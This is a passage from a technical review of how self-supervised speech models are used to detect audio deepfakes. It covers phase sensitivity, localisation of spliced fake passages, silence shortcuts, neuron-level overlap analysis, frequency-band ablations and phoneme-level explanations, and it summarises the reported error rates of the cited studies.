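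In a controlled study of smaller models, *Do Compact SSL Backbones Matter for Audio Deepfake Detection?*, Kulkarni, Dowerah and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the course of pre-training matters more than size. They attached the same back end to versions of HuBERT and WavLM with about 100 million parameters and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The versions of HuBERT with multilingual pre-training matched larger models and commercial detectors. The researchers also measured how scores changed when they slightly altered the test recordings. The WavLM versions remained confident when they were wrong, a fault that does not show up in the EER, while the multilingual HuBERT was more stable.

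Models of this size start to become practical on ordinary devices, and *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026) describes a lightweight self-supervised detector that runs in a browser plugin. Another option is to use the same computation to run several models. Serrano and colleagues added the scores of four frozen models, using the best single layer of each, and the average EER over their four test sets fell to 8.1%, from 10.6% for the best of the four alone. They also warn that an attacker can download the same frozen public model and tune fakes against its features.

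## Testing the claim of fine temporal detail

Researchers often credit detectors that work on the raw waveform with capturing fine temporal detail. Singh and colleagues write that the lower layers of XLS-R pick up phase discontinuities. *Robust Spoofed Speech Detection via Temporal Pyramid Modeling* (2026) justifies the design of an XLS-R detector partly by citing "micro-scale phase discontinuities (millisecond-level)". In *Diffuse or Confuse* (2024), a detector with a self-supervised front end detected fakes better after a diffusion vocoder had regenerated their waveforms, while a simpler network did worse. The paper attributes this to the front end's sensitivity to phase distortions and timing faults, but this claim, like the other two, is an explanation or design motive rather than a measurement.

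The claim could mean that a detector is sensitive to phase, that it responds to events lasting a few milliseconds, or that it can locate the point where a recording changes from real to fake. A detector could have any of these abilities without the others.

### Phase in networks trained from scratch

Zang, Zhang and Duan (2023), in *Phase perturbation improves channel robustness for speech spoofing countermeasures*, trained RawNet2, RawGAT-ST and AASIST on the ASVspoof 2019 LA training set and altered only the test recordings. They split each recording into magnitudes and phases, kept the magnitudes, replaced each phase value φ with a random value between φ − n/2 and φ + n/2, and converted the result back into a waveform. At the smallest setting, n = π/2, a phase moves by at most an eighth of a cycle. At n = 2π, the new phase is independent of the original.

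For comparison, they damaged the magnitudes by adding white noise to a recording and combining the noisy version's magnitudes with the original phases. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the same power, and at −10 dB a tenth. The EERs below are averages over three training runs.

| Change to the test recordings | RawNet2 | RawGAT-ST | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25% | 1.36% | 1.35% |
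| Phase shifted by up to 1/8 cycle | 9.55% | 20.09% | 21.12% |
| Phase shifted by up to 1/4 cycle | 19.56% | 29.01% | 48.87% |
| Phase fully random | 28.02% | 31.82% | 56.91% |
| Noise in magnitudes, 10 dB | 24.78% | 9.74% | 11.21% |
| Noise in magnitudes, 0 dB | 43.04% | 21.19% | 19.90% |
| Noise in magnitudes, −10 dB | 45.48% | 37.27% | 35.16% |

Even the mildest phase change raised AASIST's error from 1.35% to 21.12%. With random phase the error was about 57%, worse than chance, so AASIST tended to score fakes as more genuine than real recordings. RawNet2 was less sensitive to phase and more sensitive to noise in the magnitudes. Zang and colleagues infer that networks that do better on clean speech rely more on phase. But that pattern is based on three networks, and two of them, RawGAT-ST and AASIST, have nearly the same error on clean speech but differ by 25 points on random phase.

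The experiment is strong evidence that phase affects these networks' decisions, but it does not isolate phase perfectly. Because analysis windows overlap, the magnitudes and scrambled phases together generally do not match any actual waveform, so converting them back to audio alters the magnitudes somewhat. Scrambling also spreads a short event, such as a click, over the whole window, which damages any cue that depends on such events. And since scrambled phase is as unnatural for real speech as for fake speech, a higher error does not prove that the networks had been using the phase faults that vocoders leave.

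Adding phase to a detector that lacks it tests that last question more directly. Kim and Ban (2022), in *Phase-Aware Spoof Speech Detection Based on Res2Net with Phase Network*, started with a magnitude-only detector that had an average EER of 1.70% on the 2019 LA test. Adding the raw phase as a second input made no real difference (1.76%). Raw phase values wrap around at the end of each cycle, and Kim and Ban found that they look almost as random as noise. When a few small convolutional layers processed the phase before the main network, the EER fell to 1.07%. On A17, the attack whose clicks Tak and colleagues had linked to phase, the best run's error fell from 2.99% to 1.75%, but on another attack, A08, it rose from 1.73% to 2.67%.

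So phase carries evidence about some synthesisers, and a detector can use it without the raw waveform. Other evidence also helps, since Maciejko reduced RawNet2's error on A17 with filters that discard phase.

### Why reliance on phase helps and harms

Many synthesisers predict magnitudes and leave the vocoder to produce a matching phase. Zang and colleagues argue that this makes synthesisers most likely to make errors in phase, and that each makes different errors. Phase therefore gives a detector good evidence for identifying speech from the synthesisers in its training data, but that evidence may not apply to other synthesisers or remain after a phone call. Many codecs keep the magnitudes of both real and fake speech but alter the phase, because listeners hardly notice the change.

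If that is right, a network that depends less on phase should be more robust to transmission. Zang and colleagues retrained AASIST on untransmitted recordings with perturbed phase, then tested it on ASVspoof 2021 LA. They also report that the three conditions the organisers had withheld from entrants were the μ-law, GSM and Opus codecs.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | Phase shifted by up to 1/8 cycle in training | Phase shifted by up to 1/4 cycle in training |
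|---|---|---|---|
| No transmission | 4.68% | 4.49% | 6.72% |
| A-law | 5.87% | 6.18% | 7.00% |
| Public telephone network | 14.39% | 8.68% | 7.34% |
| G.722 | 5.75% | 5.18% | 6.41% |
| μ-law | 5.44% | 5.80% | 6.89% |
| GSM | 7.66% | 6.35% | 6.85% |
| Opus | 10.26% | 8.20% | 7.30% |
| All conditions pooled | 9.91% | 7.33% | 7.31% |

Perturbing phase during training cut the pooled error from 9.91% to 7.31%, about a quarter. All of the improvement comes from the telephone network, GSM and Opus conditions. The stronger perturbation raised the error in the other four, including untransmitted speech. The milder one has almost the same pooled error and does better in most individual conditions, so it looks like the better choice. A-law and μ-law encode the waveform directly and disturb phase less, which fits the lack of any gain there. Training on noisy magnitudes instead raised the pooled error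 to between 14.54% and 37.40%, as expected if the codecs preserve magnitudes.

### What tones reveal about wav2vec 2.0

These experiments all used networks trained from scratch. The closest equivalent for wav2vec 2.0 is work by Choi and Yeo, who fed artificial tones to the convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R, without the Transformer or any fine-tuning.

Choi and Yeo varied the pitch of a single tone from 10 Hz to 8 kHz in steps of 10 Hz, and the features formed an orderly path, with similar pitches close together. To imitate vowels, they combined three tones, one for the pitch of the voice and two for the first two formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another. The features formed a regular grid, with the two formants as its axes. Changing the pitch shifted the whole grid, so pitch had more influence than either formant. XLS-R separated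 the vowels more clearly than the English-only model did, which they attribute to the wider range of speech sounds in its training. Varying the loudness of two mixed tones also produced a grid, while adding a constant offset to the waveform did not change the features.

Choi and Yeo point out that a magnitude spectrogram also contains all of this information. They stress that wav2vec 2.0 places similar sounds close together, whereas in a spectrogram a 100 Hz tone is as far from a 200 Hz tone as from an 8 kHz tone.

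To test timing, they placed a burst at 800 Hz in the middle of a one-second tone at 200 Hz and shortened the burst from 320 milliseconds to 10. The frames that overlapped the burst still changed when it was short, but less distinctly. A 10-millisecond burst lasts 160 samples, 40% of the window used to compute each frame. The result supports sensitivity at that scale. The stronger versions of the claim require sensitivity to glitches a few samples long, which this experiment did not test.

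The experiments with tones also do not show whether the features depend on phase. In one, Choi and Yeo found that successive frames had identical features for steady tones at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 Hz. But frames are 20 milliseconds apart, and these tones complete exactly 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cycles in that time, so every frame received the same samples and the features had to match. A 110 Hz tone completes 2.2 cycles between frames, so successive frames would start at different points in its cycle, and comparing their features would have tested the effect of phase. In the other experiments, they averaged the features over time, which would hide any differences between frames.

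### Whether detectors built on wav2vec 2.0 use phase

No published experiment appears to have scrambled the phase of real and fake recordings and measured the effect on a detector built on wav2vec 2.0. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, identifying which of ten synthesisers produced a recording. In *Perceptible or Not?*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for this task, then added small random shifts to the phase. One classifier combined a frozen WavLM with AASIST, and the other used w2v-BERT, a pre-trained model that takes a mel spectrogram as input instead of the waveform.

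Phase shifts of up to 0.2 radians, about 3% of a cycle, reduced the accuracy of the WavLM classifier by 11.3%, and shifts twice as large reduced it by 19.4%. For the w2v-BERT classifier, the reductions were 0.8% and 2.4%. These shifts are much smaller than the mildest that Zang and colleagues tried, and listeners mostly could not hear them. WavLM's larger losses suggest that its features retain phase information, and it has the same kind of convolutional layers as wav2vec 2.0. But the two classifiers also had different back ends, and the w2v-BERT classifier was more accurate to begin with. Magnitudes mattered more than phase, since smoothing them slightly across frequency reduced the WavLM classifier's accuracy by 41.9%.

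Evidence from real-versus-fake detection is more indirect. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) describes a detector that combines a frozen WavLM with 152 hand-designed measurements, seven of which describe phase. When Won switched off the hand-designed part of the trained detector, its EER on synthetic speech fell from 2.19% to 1.52%. Won argues that WavLM's features already contain the relevant traces. The seven phase measurements may instead have been too crude to help, and the experiment does not rule out either explanation.

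A cleaner test could use pairs of recordings that are meant to differ only in phase. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one small network on such pairs in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*. Each pair contains real speech and the same speech with its phase replaced by one computed from the magnitudes. Scoring these pairs with an XLS-R detector would show directly whether it responds to that kind of fault.

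### Finding a fake passage in real speech

An attacker can replace only a word or phrase and leave the rest of a recording genuine. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) introduced PartialSpoof, a database of such recordings built from ASVspoof 2019 LA, to test whether detectors could handle them. Researchers also commonly use HAD (Half-Truth Audio Detection), which is in Chinese, and LlamaPartialSpoof, which imitates disinformation and joins the pieces in several ways.

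To locate the fake part of a clip, a detector scores each frame instead of the whole clip. The frame EER is the EER with each frame counted as a separate trial. It depends on the frame length, and many papers use 160 milliseconds for PartialSpoof, although wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM produce features every 20 milliseconds.

The table compares two recent systems. Mao, Huang and Qian (2026), in *Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning*, used XLS-R and WavLM as front ends, and the table gives the WavLM results. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, trained a small network on frozen WavLM features, and the table gives the results for the twelfth layer.

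| System | Trained on | Tested on | Frame length | Frame EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | PartialSpoof | PartialSpoof | 160 ms | 3.00% |
| Mao and colleagues | HAD | HAD | 20 ms | 0.05% |
| Mao and colleagues | PartialSpoof | LlamaPartialSpoof, crossfaded joins | 20 ms | 36.60% |
| Su and colleagues | PartialSpoof | PartialSpoof | 20 ms | 8.28% |
| Su and colleagues | PartialSpoof | HAD | 20 ms | 38.74% |
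| Su and colleagues | PartialSpoof | LlamaPartialSpoof, crossfaded joins | 20 ms | 40.82% |

Locating synthetic speech works well within one collection, even at 20 milliseconds, but comes close to failing across collections. Su and colleagues would have chosen the sixth layer based on their development data, but that layer had an EER of 56.58% on HAD, which is worse than chance.

Su and colleagues also counted how many fake passages their detector found. A run of flagged frames counted as a hit if it overlapped a true passage by at least half of their combined length. On PartialSpoof, the versions that score each frame separately found between 54% and 69% of the passages shorter than 100 milliseconds. Averaging the features over each speech sound before scoring reduced this to between 16% and 21%, although in one comparison the frame EER was almost unchanged. The version that uses WavLM's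 last layer was correct for a little under half of the passages it reported. This is the best available measure of how these detectors handle brief events, but it covers events lasting tens of milliseconds, not single milliseconds.

The accuracy of the labels limits how precisely a detector's timing can be tested. *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (2026) describes a detector that predicts the start and end times of a fake passage directly, without rounding them to frames. An analysis of the detector's timing errors led the researchers to realign the labels of PartialEdit, a collection of recordings altered with neural speech-editing tools.

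Other work locates synthetic speech much more coarsely. In *LENS-DF*, Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025) joined ten noisy clips from different speakers into one long recording and classified it in four-second pieces. Their detector used MMS, a multilingual relative of XLS-R. After training on short clean clips, its EER was 0.15% on such clips and 2.9% on the long recordings. Training on noisy four-second pieces reduced the EER on the long recordings to 0.6%.

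### The join or the fake passage

A detector can do well on spliced recordings by finding the joins. *WeDefense* (2026) applied Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each frame contributes to a network's score, to a detector with a self-supervised front end. It found, as an earlier study had, that the joined parts of PartialSpoof recordings contribute most. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) deliberately finds the joins first and then classifies each stretch between them. Even detectors for wholly fake speech can react to cuts, as Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) observed in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* with some WavLM-based systems.

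Genuine speech can contain joins too, since journalists and podcasters often edit recordings. In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026), some detectors gave higher fake scores to the part of a genuine recording that contained a splice.

Mao and colleagues found that their baseline often flagged the join but classified the fake speech after it as real. They trained the network to also predict whether each frame lies at the start, middle or end of a real or fake stretch, and they spliced random clips together during training so that some joins connected real speech to real speech. On PartialSpoof, with XLS-R, the position labels reduced the frame EER from 3.95% to 3.50%, and the extra splicing reduced it further to 3.32%.

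The results on LlamaPartialSpoof are less favourable to the explanation that detectors fail on new collections mainly because they rely too much on joins. Position labels lowered the error from 38.62% to 35.33%, but a simpler training signal that marks only the transitions lowered it to 36.11%. The extra splicing, which targets reliance on joins most directly, left the error at 35.52%. If the explanation were right, the splicing would probably have helped more.

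Li, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Frame-level Temporal Difference Learning for Partial Deepfake Speech Detection*, look for irregular movement throughout the recording. They take the difference between each XLS-R frame and the next, scale it to length one, and call it Δxₜ. The similarity between successive differences,

cos θₜ = Δxₜ · Δxₜ₊₁

is 1 if the features keep moving in the same direction and −1 if they turn straight back. On the 2019 LA training data, real speech had a higher average and less variation than fakes. The paper reads this as smoother, more natural progression. It also reports that the plain average of the differences is larger for real speech, but that is weaker evidence. Averaged over a clip, the differences between neighbouring frames cancel, and only the gap between the first and last frame remains. A difference in how recordings begin and end, such as their silences,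 could produce the same result.

Their detector uses the differences to weight the frames and needs only one label per recording. Its EER for whole recordings on PartialSpoof was 0.59%, against 0.87% without the difference module and 0.76% when the direction of the differences was discarded. The evidence that it finds fake passages frame by frame is a few plotted examples. The other evidence is that, after training on PartialSpoof, it had an EER of 0.71% on the wholly fake recordings of 2019 LA, which contain no such joins. This shows that it is sensitive to more than joins, but an earlier wav2vec 2.0 detector without the module reached 0.77% on the same test, and the two collections share their synthesisers.

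Su and colleagues tested this by replacing 400 milliseconds of each of 500 genuine recordings with other speech from the same speaker, genuine in one version and synthetic in the other. A detector that responded only to the joins would flag both versions equally often. Their detector, this time using WavLM's last layer, had a false-alarm rate of 2.89% on unedited speech and 25.63% on the genuine inserts. It missed 8.98% of the synthetic inserts, not counting the 60 milliseconds around each join. When the joins were smoothed over 50 milliseconds, it still detected most of the synthetic inserts, missing 7.18%.

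The detector evidently responds to both synthetic speech and the joins left by editing. It flags synthetic inserts far more often than genuine ones, yet a harmless edit multiplies its false alarms by nine. Leaving out the frames next to the joins does not remove the joins' influence, because each score draws on 29 frames, or 580 milliseconds, and WavLM's Transformer has already mixed in information from the rest of the clip. Synthetic inserts may also fit their surroundings less well than genuine ones.

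Training on both kinds of insert reduced the false alarms on genuine inserts to 5.48% but raised the misses to 22.31%. Part of that trade-off comes from the choice of threshold, because the retrained detector ranked synthetic inserts above genuine ones slightly more reliably than before. With a stricter threshold, set to give 1% false alarms on the development data, retraining cut the extra false alarms caused by genuine splices from 8.48 percentage points to 1.06, while the misses stayed almost unchanged at about a third of the synthetic speech.

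## What the self-supervised features respond to

The splicing experiments showed that a detector can respond to an edit as well as to synthetic speech. Similarly, a detector may separate wholly fake recordings from real ones by traces of synthesis or by a shortcut that works only in one collection. Researchers can't tell which from the error rate on that collection, so they examine the features directly or alter the recordings and measure how the scores change.

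### What each method can prove

A probing classifier is a small model that learns to predict some property, such as pitch, from the features of a frozen network. If it succeeds on new speakers, the features contain that property in a form a simple model can read, but a detector may not use it. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, probed all 12 layers of the base version of WavLM with linear regression. For average pitch, R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts, was 0.91 at the first layer and 0.73 at the eighth. But the third to fifth layers were generally the best at separating real speech from fake, so how well a layer encodes pitch does not explain how well it detects. The probes also predicted recording length from every layer with an R² of at least 0.90, though length is almost useless for detection. A classifier that used only the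 amount of padding needed to fill a four-second window had an EER between 41.6% and 48.9%.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. In preliminary tests for *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, logistic regression on frozen features was close to chance on unseen datasets, so Beheshti and colleagues switched to decision trees. But they measured accuracy, which depends on the decision threshold, so a badly placed threshold may explain the failure. Elabid and Arar cite earlier work in which logistic regression on features from the largest XLS-R model had an EER of 7.2% on In-the-Wild, far better than chance.

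Interventions test dependence more directly by changing one thing about a recording and measuring the effect on a trained detector. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) lists such changes, including adding four seconds of digital silence or noise before or after the speech, removing a range of frequencies, and changing the volume. However, an altered recording may be unlike anything in the training data. If the error rises when a frequency band is removed, the band may have carried evidence the detector used, or the filtering may have disturbed the network in some other way.

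In the base version of WavLM, adding silence (zeros) to the end of a clip changes the features of the speech before it, because the first convolutional layer rescales each filter's output using its mean and variance over the whole clip. Elabid and Arar found that padding clips to four seconds changed the fourth layer's features by 31% of their average size. A mask that makes the Transformer ignore the padding only halved the change, because the mask does not affect the convolutional layers.

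Phoneme-level scoring estimates how much each moment contributes to the detector's score and averages these estimates over each speech sound. The result is easy to read, but the Transformer mixes information across the clip, so a high value on an "s" does not prove that the fault is in the "s". Neuron statistics compare which units in the network are active for real and for fake speech. They can measure how much the real-fake difference overlaps with another factor, such as silence, but this is a correlation, and a factor may score highly because it is correlated with an unmeasured one.

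### Silence as a shortcut

The real recordings in ASVspoof 2019 LA have much more silence at the start and end than most of the fakes. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training data because arbitrary pauses make training harder, so the synthetic speech starts almost immediately. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the length of each recording's opening silence. Its EER on the evaluation set was 15.12%.

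They then trimmed the silence from the ends of the test recordings, which raised the EER of an LSTM trained on the original recordings from 7.35% to 35.32%. RawNet2's EER rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when they trimmed its training data, though Elabid and Arar point out that the description does not make clear whether the team also trimmed its test data. In the 2021 challenge, Liu and colleagues likewise found that cutting only the silence at the two ends made recordings much harder to classify.

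Silence can be a valid cue for detecting synthetic speech. Müller and colleagues note that real silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may fail to imitate. The length of the silence, however, is a false cue because it depends on how the files were prepared.

Trimming only the test data measures how much a detector depends on silence, while trimming both training and test data measures how hard the task is without it. Elabid and Arar tested all four combinations on each layer of the frozen WavLM, with a small classifier on top and five random seeds. They trimmed everything at the two ends that was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part. These are the EERs for the fourth layer:

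| Training data | 2019 LA, original | 2019 LA, trimmed | In-the-Wild, original | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48% | 7.75% | 18.26% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% | 16.93% | 15.08% |

On the 2019 data, trimming the test recordings multiplied the first classifier's error by five and hardly affected the second's. WavLM was the same in every case, so the training data determined whether the classifier used silence. The same thing happened at every layer. For classifiers trained on the original recordings, trimming the test set raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 points, with the largest rise at the first layer.

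The silence cue is reversed on In-the-Wild. The median opening silence in the 2019 evaluation set is 0.77 seconds for real speech and 0.05 seconds for fakes, but on In-the-Wild it is zero for real speech and 0.24 seconds for fakes. A classifier trained only on the silences in the 2019 data had an EER of 19% to 23% on the 2019 test and 49% to 58% on In-the-Wild. Trimming the silences from both training and test data lowered the error on In-the-Wild at most layers. The gain at layer 4 could be chance, because the collection has only 54 speakers, but the gains at layers 5 to 9 were statistically reliable.

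The cue helps detect some synthesisers more than others. Trimming raised the EER by 17 to 24 points on A10, a text-to-speech attack whose acoustic model produces no silence at the ends. It lowered the EER by about one point on A17, the voice conversion attack that alters a real waveform.

Trimming does not remove the cue completely. After the 40-decibel trim, silence lengths alone still gave an EER of about 33% to 36%, partly because a faint noise before a pause stops the trimming too early. A stricter 15-decibel threshold removes more, but it cuts a median of 54% from real evaluation recordings, and some of that is probably quiet speech. So the 5.99% in the table may still depend partly on silence.

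### Evidence Subspace Projection

Those experiments show what a classifier does with silence, but not how much silence contributes to the difference between real and fake speech inside the pre-trained network. *Evidence Subspace Projection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this for silence and eight other factors, using the 300-million-parameter XLS-R and a HuBERT model. The method works on neurons, here meaning the inner units of the small network that processes each frame separately in every Transformer block.

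It begins by giving each frame one of the cluster labels that HuBERT uses as training targets. These labels are finer than phonemes, and they let the method compare frames that contain similar sounds. In each frame, a neuron counts as active if its output is among the highest 1%. For a label g, such as "fake", a cluster t and a neuron n, the method then computes

P_g(n | t) = (frames of cluster t with label g in which n is active) / (all frames of cluster t with label g)

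Random activity would give a value of 0.01, and a neuron that exceeds this counts as responding to that cluster under that label. The share of clusters a neuron responds to gives one number per neuron. Joining these numbers across all layers gives a list, x_g, that describes the label.

The next step finds what sets each label apart. The method subtracts from x_g the average list of the other labels in the same group. For the pair real and fake, this gives

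r_fake = x_fake − x_real

which is the direction in which the network's activity differs between fake and real recordings. Xiao and colleagues rescale it so that no single neuron dominates and its length is one. They do the same for every label of the factor under study, for example "silence" and "speech", or each codec. Together the resulting directions span a subspace, and the overlap is

E = ‖Qᵀ r_fake‖²

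where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that cover the subspace. E is 1 if the real-fake direction lies entirely within the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. With only two labels, as for silence, the subspace is a single line and E is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. An angle of 60 degrees gives 0.25. Factors with more labels span more dimensions and overlap more by chance, so Xiao and colleagues divide E by the effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that the factor really uses. For a factor with many labels, the total overlap can therefore be several times the reported figure.

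Frames at the start and end counted as silence if they were at least 30 decibels quieter than the loudest part, and all other frames counted as speech. The table shows the overlap in four versions of XLS-R. The post-trained version learned from a very large and varied collection of real and fake speech.

| XLS-R | ASVspoof 2019 LA | ASVspoof 2021 DF | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
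| Frozen | 14.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019 LA | 30.0% | 20.9% | 12.8% | 9.9% |
| Fine-tuned on ASVspoof 5 | 18.6% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Post-trained | 22.1% | 10.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Silence already overlaps with the real-fake direction in the frozen model, by 14.1% on the 2019 data but hardly at all on In-the-Wild. Frozen HuBERT is similar, at 13.0% and 0.5%. An overlap of 14.1% corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees, so most of the direction is unrelated to silence even on the 2019 data. A frozen model does not classify recordings, so the overlap means only that neurons sensitive to silence are among those whose activity differs between the real and fake recordings in this collection, and that a classifier trained on it could use them.

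Fine-tuning on the 2019 data roughly doubles the overlap on that collection and raises it everywhere else, including In-the-Wild. Training on more varied data produces a smaller overlap, but on the 2019 recordings it still exceeds the frozen model's. The post-trained model's 22.1% is surprisingly high given how much varied speech it was trained on, although some of the test sets share data with its training set. Varied training therefore weakens the shortcut only relative to fine-tuning on the 2019 data.

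Most other factors overlap less with the real-fake direction. In the frozen models, the overlap for gender never exceeds 1.4%. For codec, it reaches at most 4.3% in XLS-R and 7.0% in HuBERT. The four frequency bands and the contrast between tonal and noisy sounds show no consistent pattern across collections. Fine-tuning on the 2019 data generally strengthens these signal-level factors more than fine-tuning on ASVspoof 5 does, probably because the 2019 recordings are so uniform that recording conditions become hard to separate from the labels.

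In the frozen models, what distinguishes fake from real speech overlaps most with what distinguishes one type of attack from another, at 19.2% for XLS-R and 29.6% for HuBERT on ASVspoof 5. Xiao and colleagues traced this overlap to ordinary text-to-speech, whose direction pointed towards real speech, while text-to-speech with added adversarial noise pointed towards fake. The method exaggerates the effect, because subtracting one kind of text-to-speech from the other removes the faults they share. Without that subtraction, the similarity between text-to-speech and real speech in XLS-R fell from 0.73 to 0.28 but was still above average, so these fakes somewhat resemble real speech in the features of a model that has not yet been trained to detect them.

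Squaring removes the sign, so E does not show whether silence points towards real or fake. The 1% threshold is also unreliable for rare combinations of cluster and label. If a cluster occurs fewer than 100 times under a label, a single activation exceeds the threshold, so labels with little data may appear to activate more neurons than they do.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the overlap with attack type and vocoder predicts errors. In 22 comparisons between fine-tuned XLS-R and HuBERT, XLS-R had the lower EER every time and the smaller overlap 18 times. The model with the smaller overlap therefore had the lower EER in 18 comparisons, but any other measure on which XLS-R usually scores lower would predict the errors equally well.

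XLS-R fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019 LA had an EER of 0.25% on that collection and 17.98% on ASVspoof 5. When fine-tuned on ASVspoof 5, it had an EER of 5.69% on that collection's test set and 15.75% on the 2019 data. HuBERT did worse in both cross-collection tests, at 22.47% and 16.69% respectively. Training on ASVspoof 5 makes the model depend much less on silence, but it still transfers almost as badly. Silence is therefore only part of the problem, and reducing reliance on one known shortcut does not guarantee that a detector will generalise.

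### Frequency bands and background sound

Recordings often contain sounds besides speech, and these may be synthetic too. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, used a collection in which the speech and a background event can each be real or fake. They trained detectors to accept a recording only if both parts were real. One detector used XLS-R and another used the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, each with a single linear layer on top and all weights fine-tuned. Two more used Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio and has its own Whisper encoder.

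To find which frequencies carry the evidence, they removed one frequency band at a time from the test recordings, without retraining, using a filter that left phase intact. The table gives average EERs over three seeds. In the "fake speech" columns the background is real, and in the "fake event" columns the speech is real.

| Band removed | XLS-R, fake speech | Whisper, fake speech | XLS-R, fake event | Whisper, fake event |
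|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.21% | 23.15% | 9.50% | 8.29% |
| 0–0.8 kHz | 32.53% | 26.68% | 12.78% | 18.30% |
| 0.8–2.4 kHz | 23.67% | 23.95% | 11.39% | 25.34% |
| 2.4–4 kHz | 24.81% | 26.06% | 9.00% | 11.25% |
| 4–5.6 kHz | 23.26% | 22.86% | 10.43% | 10.26% |
| 5.6–7.2 kHz | 24.66% | 24.93% | 13.15% | 13.44% |
| 7.2–8 kHz | 22.37% | 28.43% | 26.15% | 27.23% |

For fake speech, XLS-R depends most on the lowest band, which contains the pitch of the voice and much of the energy of vowels. Removing this band raises the EER by more than 11 points, while removing any other raises it by no more than four. The Whisper detector depends most on the top band. Removing that band raises its EER by about five points, and the increase varies more between seeds than it does for XLS-R. For fake events, both detectors depend most on the top band.

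This is reasonable evidence that XLS-R's features direct a detector towards the voice. But a speech model also gets much of its information about its input from the low band, so removing that band may damage the features generally instead of hiding a trace of synthesis. If a detector trained on filtered speech kept its accuracy, that would support general damage as the explanation.

Ge and colleagues conclude that the encoder, not the classifier behind it, determines which frequencies matter. The two Qwen2-Audio detectors don't fit this conclusion well. They also use a Whisper encoder, but removing the top band slightly lowered their EERs on fake speech, from 23.74% to 21.39% and from 23.25% to 21.32%.

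Fake speech appears much harder to detect than fake events in the first row, mostly because of one speech generator, SoulX-Podcast, which produces podcast-style speech and was absent from the training data. XLS-R had an EER of 36.70% on its speech, compared with 4.61% on fakes from MLAAD and 4.08% on those from ASVspoof 5, both of which were in the training data. Whether the background was real or fake made little difference for these two sources, but a fake background reduced the EER on SoulX-Podcast to 16.34%, presumably because the detector could recognise the background instead. The band results combine all three speech sources, so they may partly reflect how filtering changes the errors on SoulX-Podcast, whose speech the detector could barely recognise as fake even without filtering.

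### Speech sounds and formants

A forensic expert would rather cite a faulty consonant as evidence than a neuron's activation. Some sounds are probably harder to fake than others. Vowels are nearly periodic, which suits vocoders, whereas a "t" is a short burst and an "s" is broadband noise. Formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels, can also reveal fakes. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) cites measurements in which synthetic formants were implausibly narrow, because generators do not reproduce how the body damps sound.

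One detector combines two frozen models, XLS-R and a wav2vec 2.0 model that recognises 61 types of speech sound. For each type, a query gathers information from the XLS-R frames by attention, and a learned weight determines how much that type contributes to the final score. On ASVspoof 2019 LA, with the silence at the ends trimmed, the detector's EER was 7.46%, compared with 6.95% for a similar detector that doesn't use the speech sound types. Stops (such as "t" and "p"), fricatives (such as "s"), affricates (such as "ch") and brief pauses received high weights, and vowels received low ones.

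To check these weights, Chhibber and colleagues trained separate versions that could each use only one group of sounds. The EER ranged from about 6.6% for stops to about 8.2% for vowels. They warn that some groups occur more often than others, so the versions had different amounts of training data. Vowels are common, though, so this should have helped the vowel version.

The narrow range of the results is more informative than their order. Each group alone does about as well as the full detector, which would be odd if the evidence were concentrated in particular sounds. The architecture may explain this, because a query for "t" can gather information from any frame, including frames where no "t" occurs. A query's label therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from that sound. The weights also change with the data. On ASVspoof 5, symbols for pauses and closures rank highest, even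 though the team had trimmed the ends of those recordings too.

In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) trained a detector made of a frozen WavLM and one convolutional layer, which has an EER of 8.52% on ASVspoof 5. To explain the trained detector, they used Grad-CAM to estimate how much each frame supports "real" and how much it supports "fake". They then transcribed the speech automatically, matched the transcript to the audio and averaged the estimates over each sound.

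The importance of each of the 25 highest-scoring phonemes depended on the attack. The effect was strongest for the vowel in "go", but even there the attack accounted for only 13.5% of the variation. Vowels and fricatives differed most between attacks, whereas Chhibber and colleagues found that vowels matter least overall. These results are compatible, but together they offer little support for a fixed list of sounds that reveal synthetic speech. The most important phonemes also differed between speakers.

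Between 7% and 25% of the estimated evidence fell on pauses and other non-speech, depending on the attack. Support for "real" tended to peak near the boundaries between sounds, at a median distance of 10 to 15 milliseconds, while support for "fake" tended to peak inside sounds, at a median of 37 to 56 milliseconds from a boundary. WavLM's frames are 20 milliseconds apart, so its features cannot resolve a distance of 10 to 15 milliseconds. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM does not establish causes and that another architecture might give different explanations.

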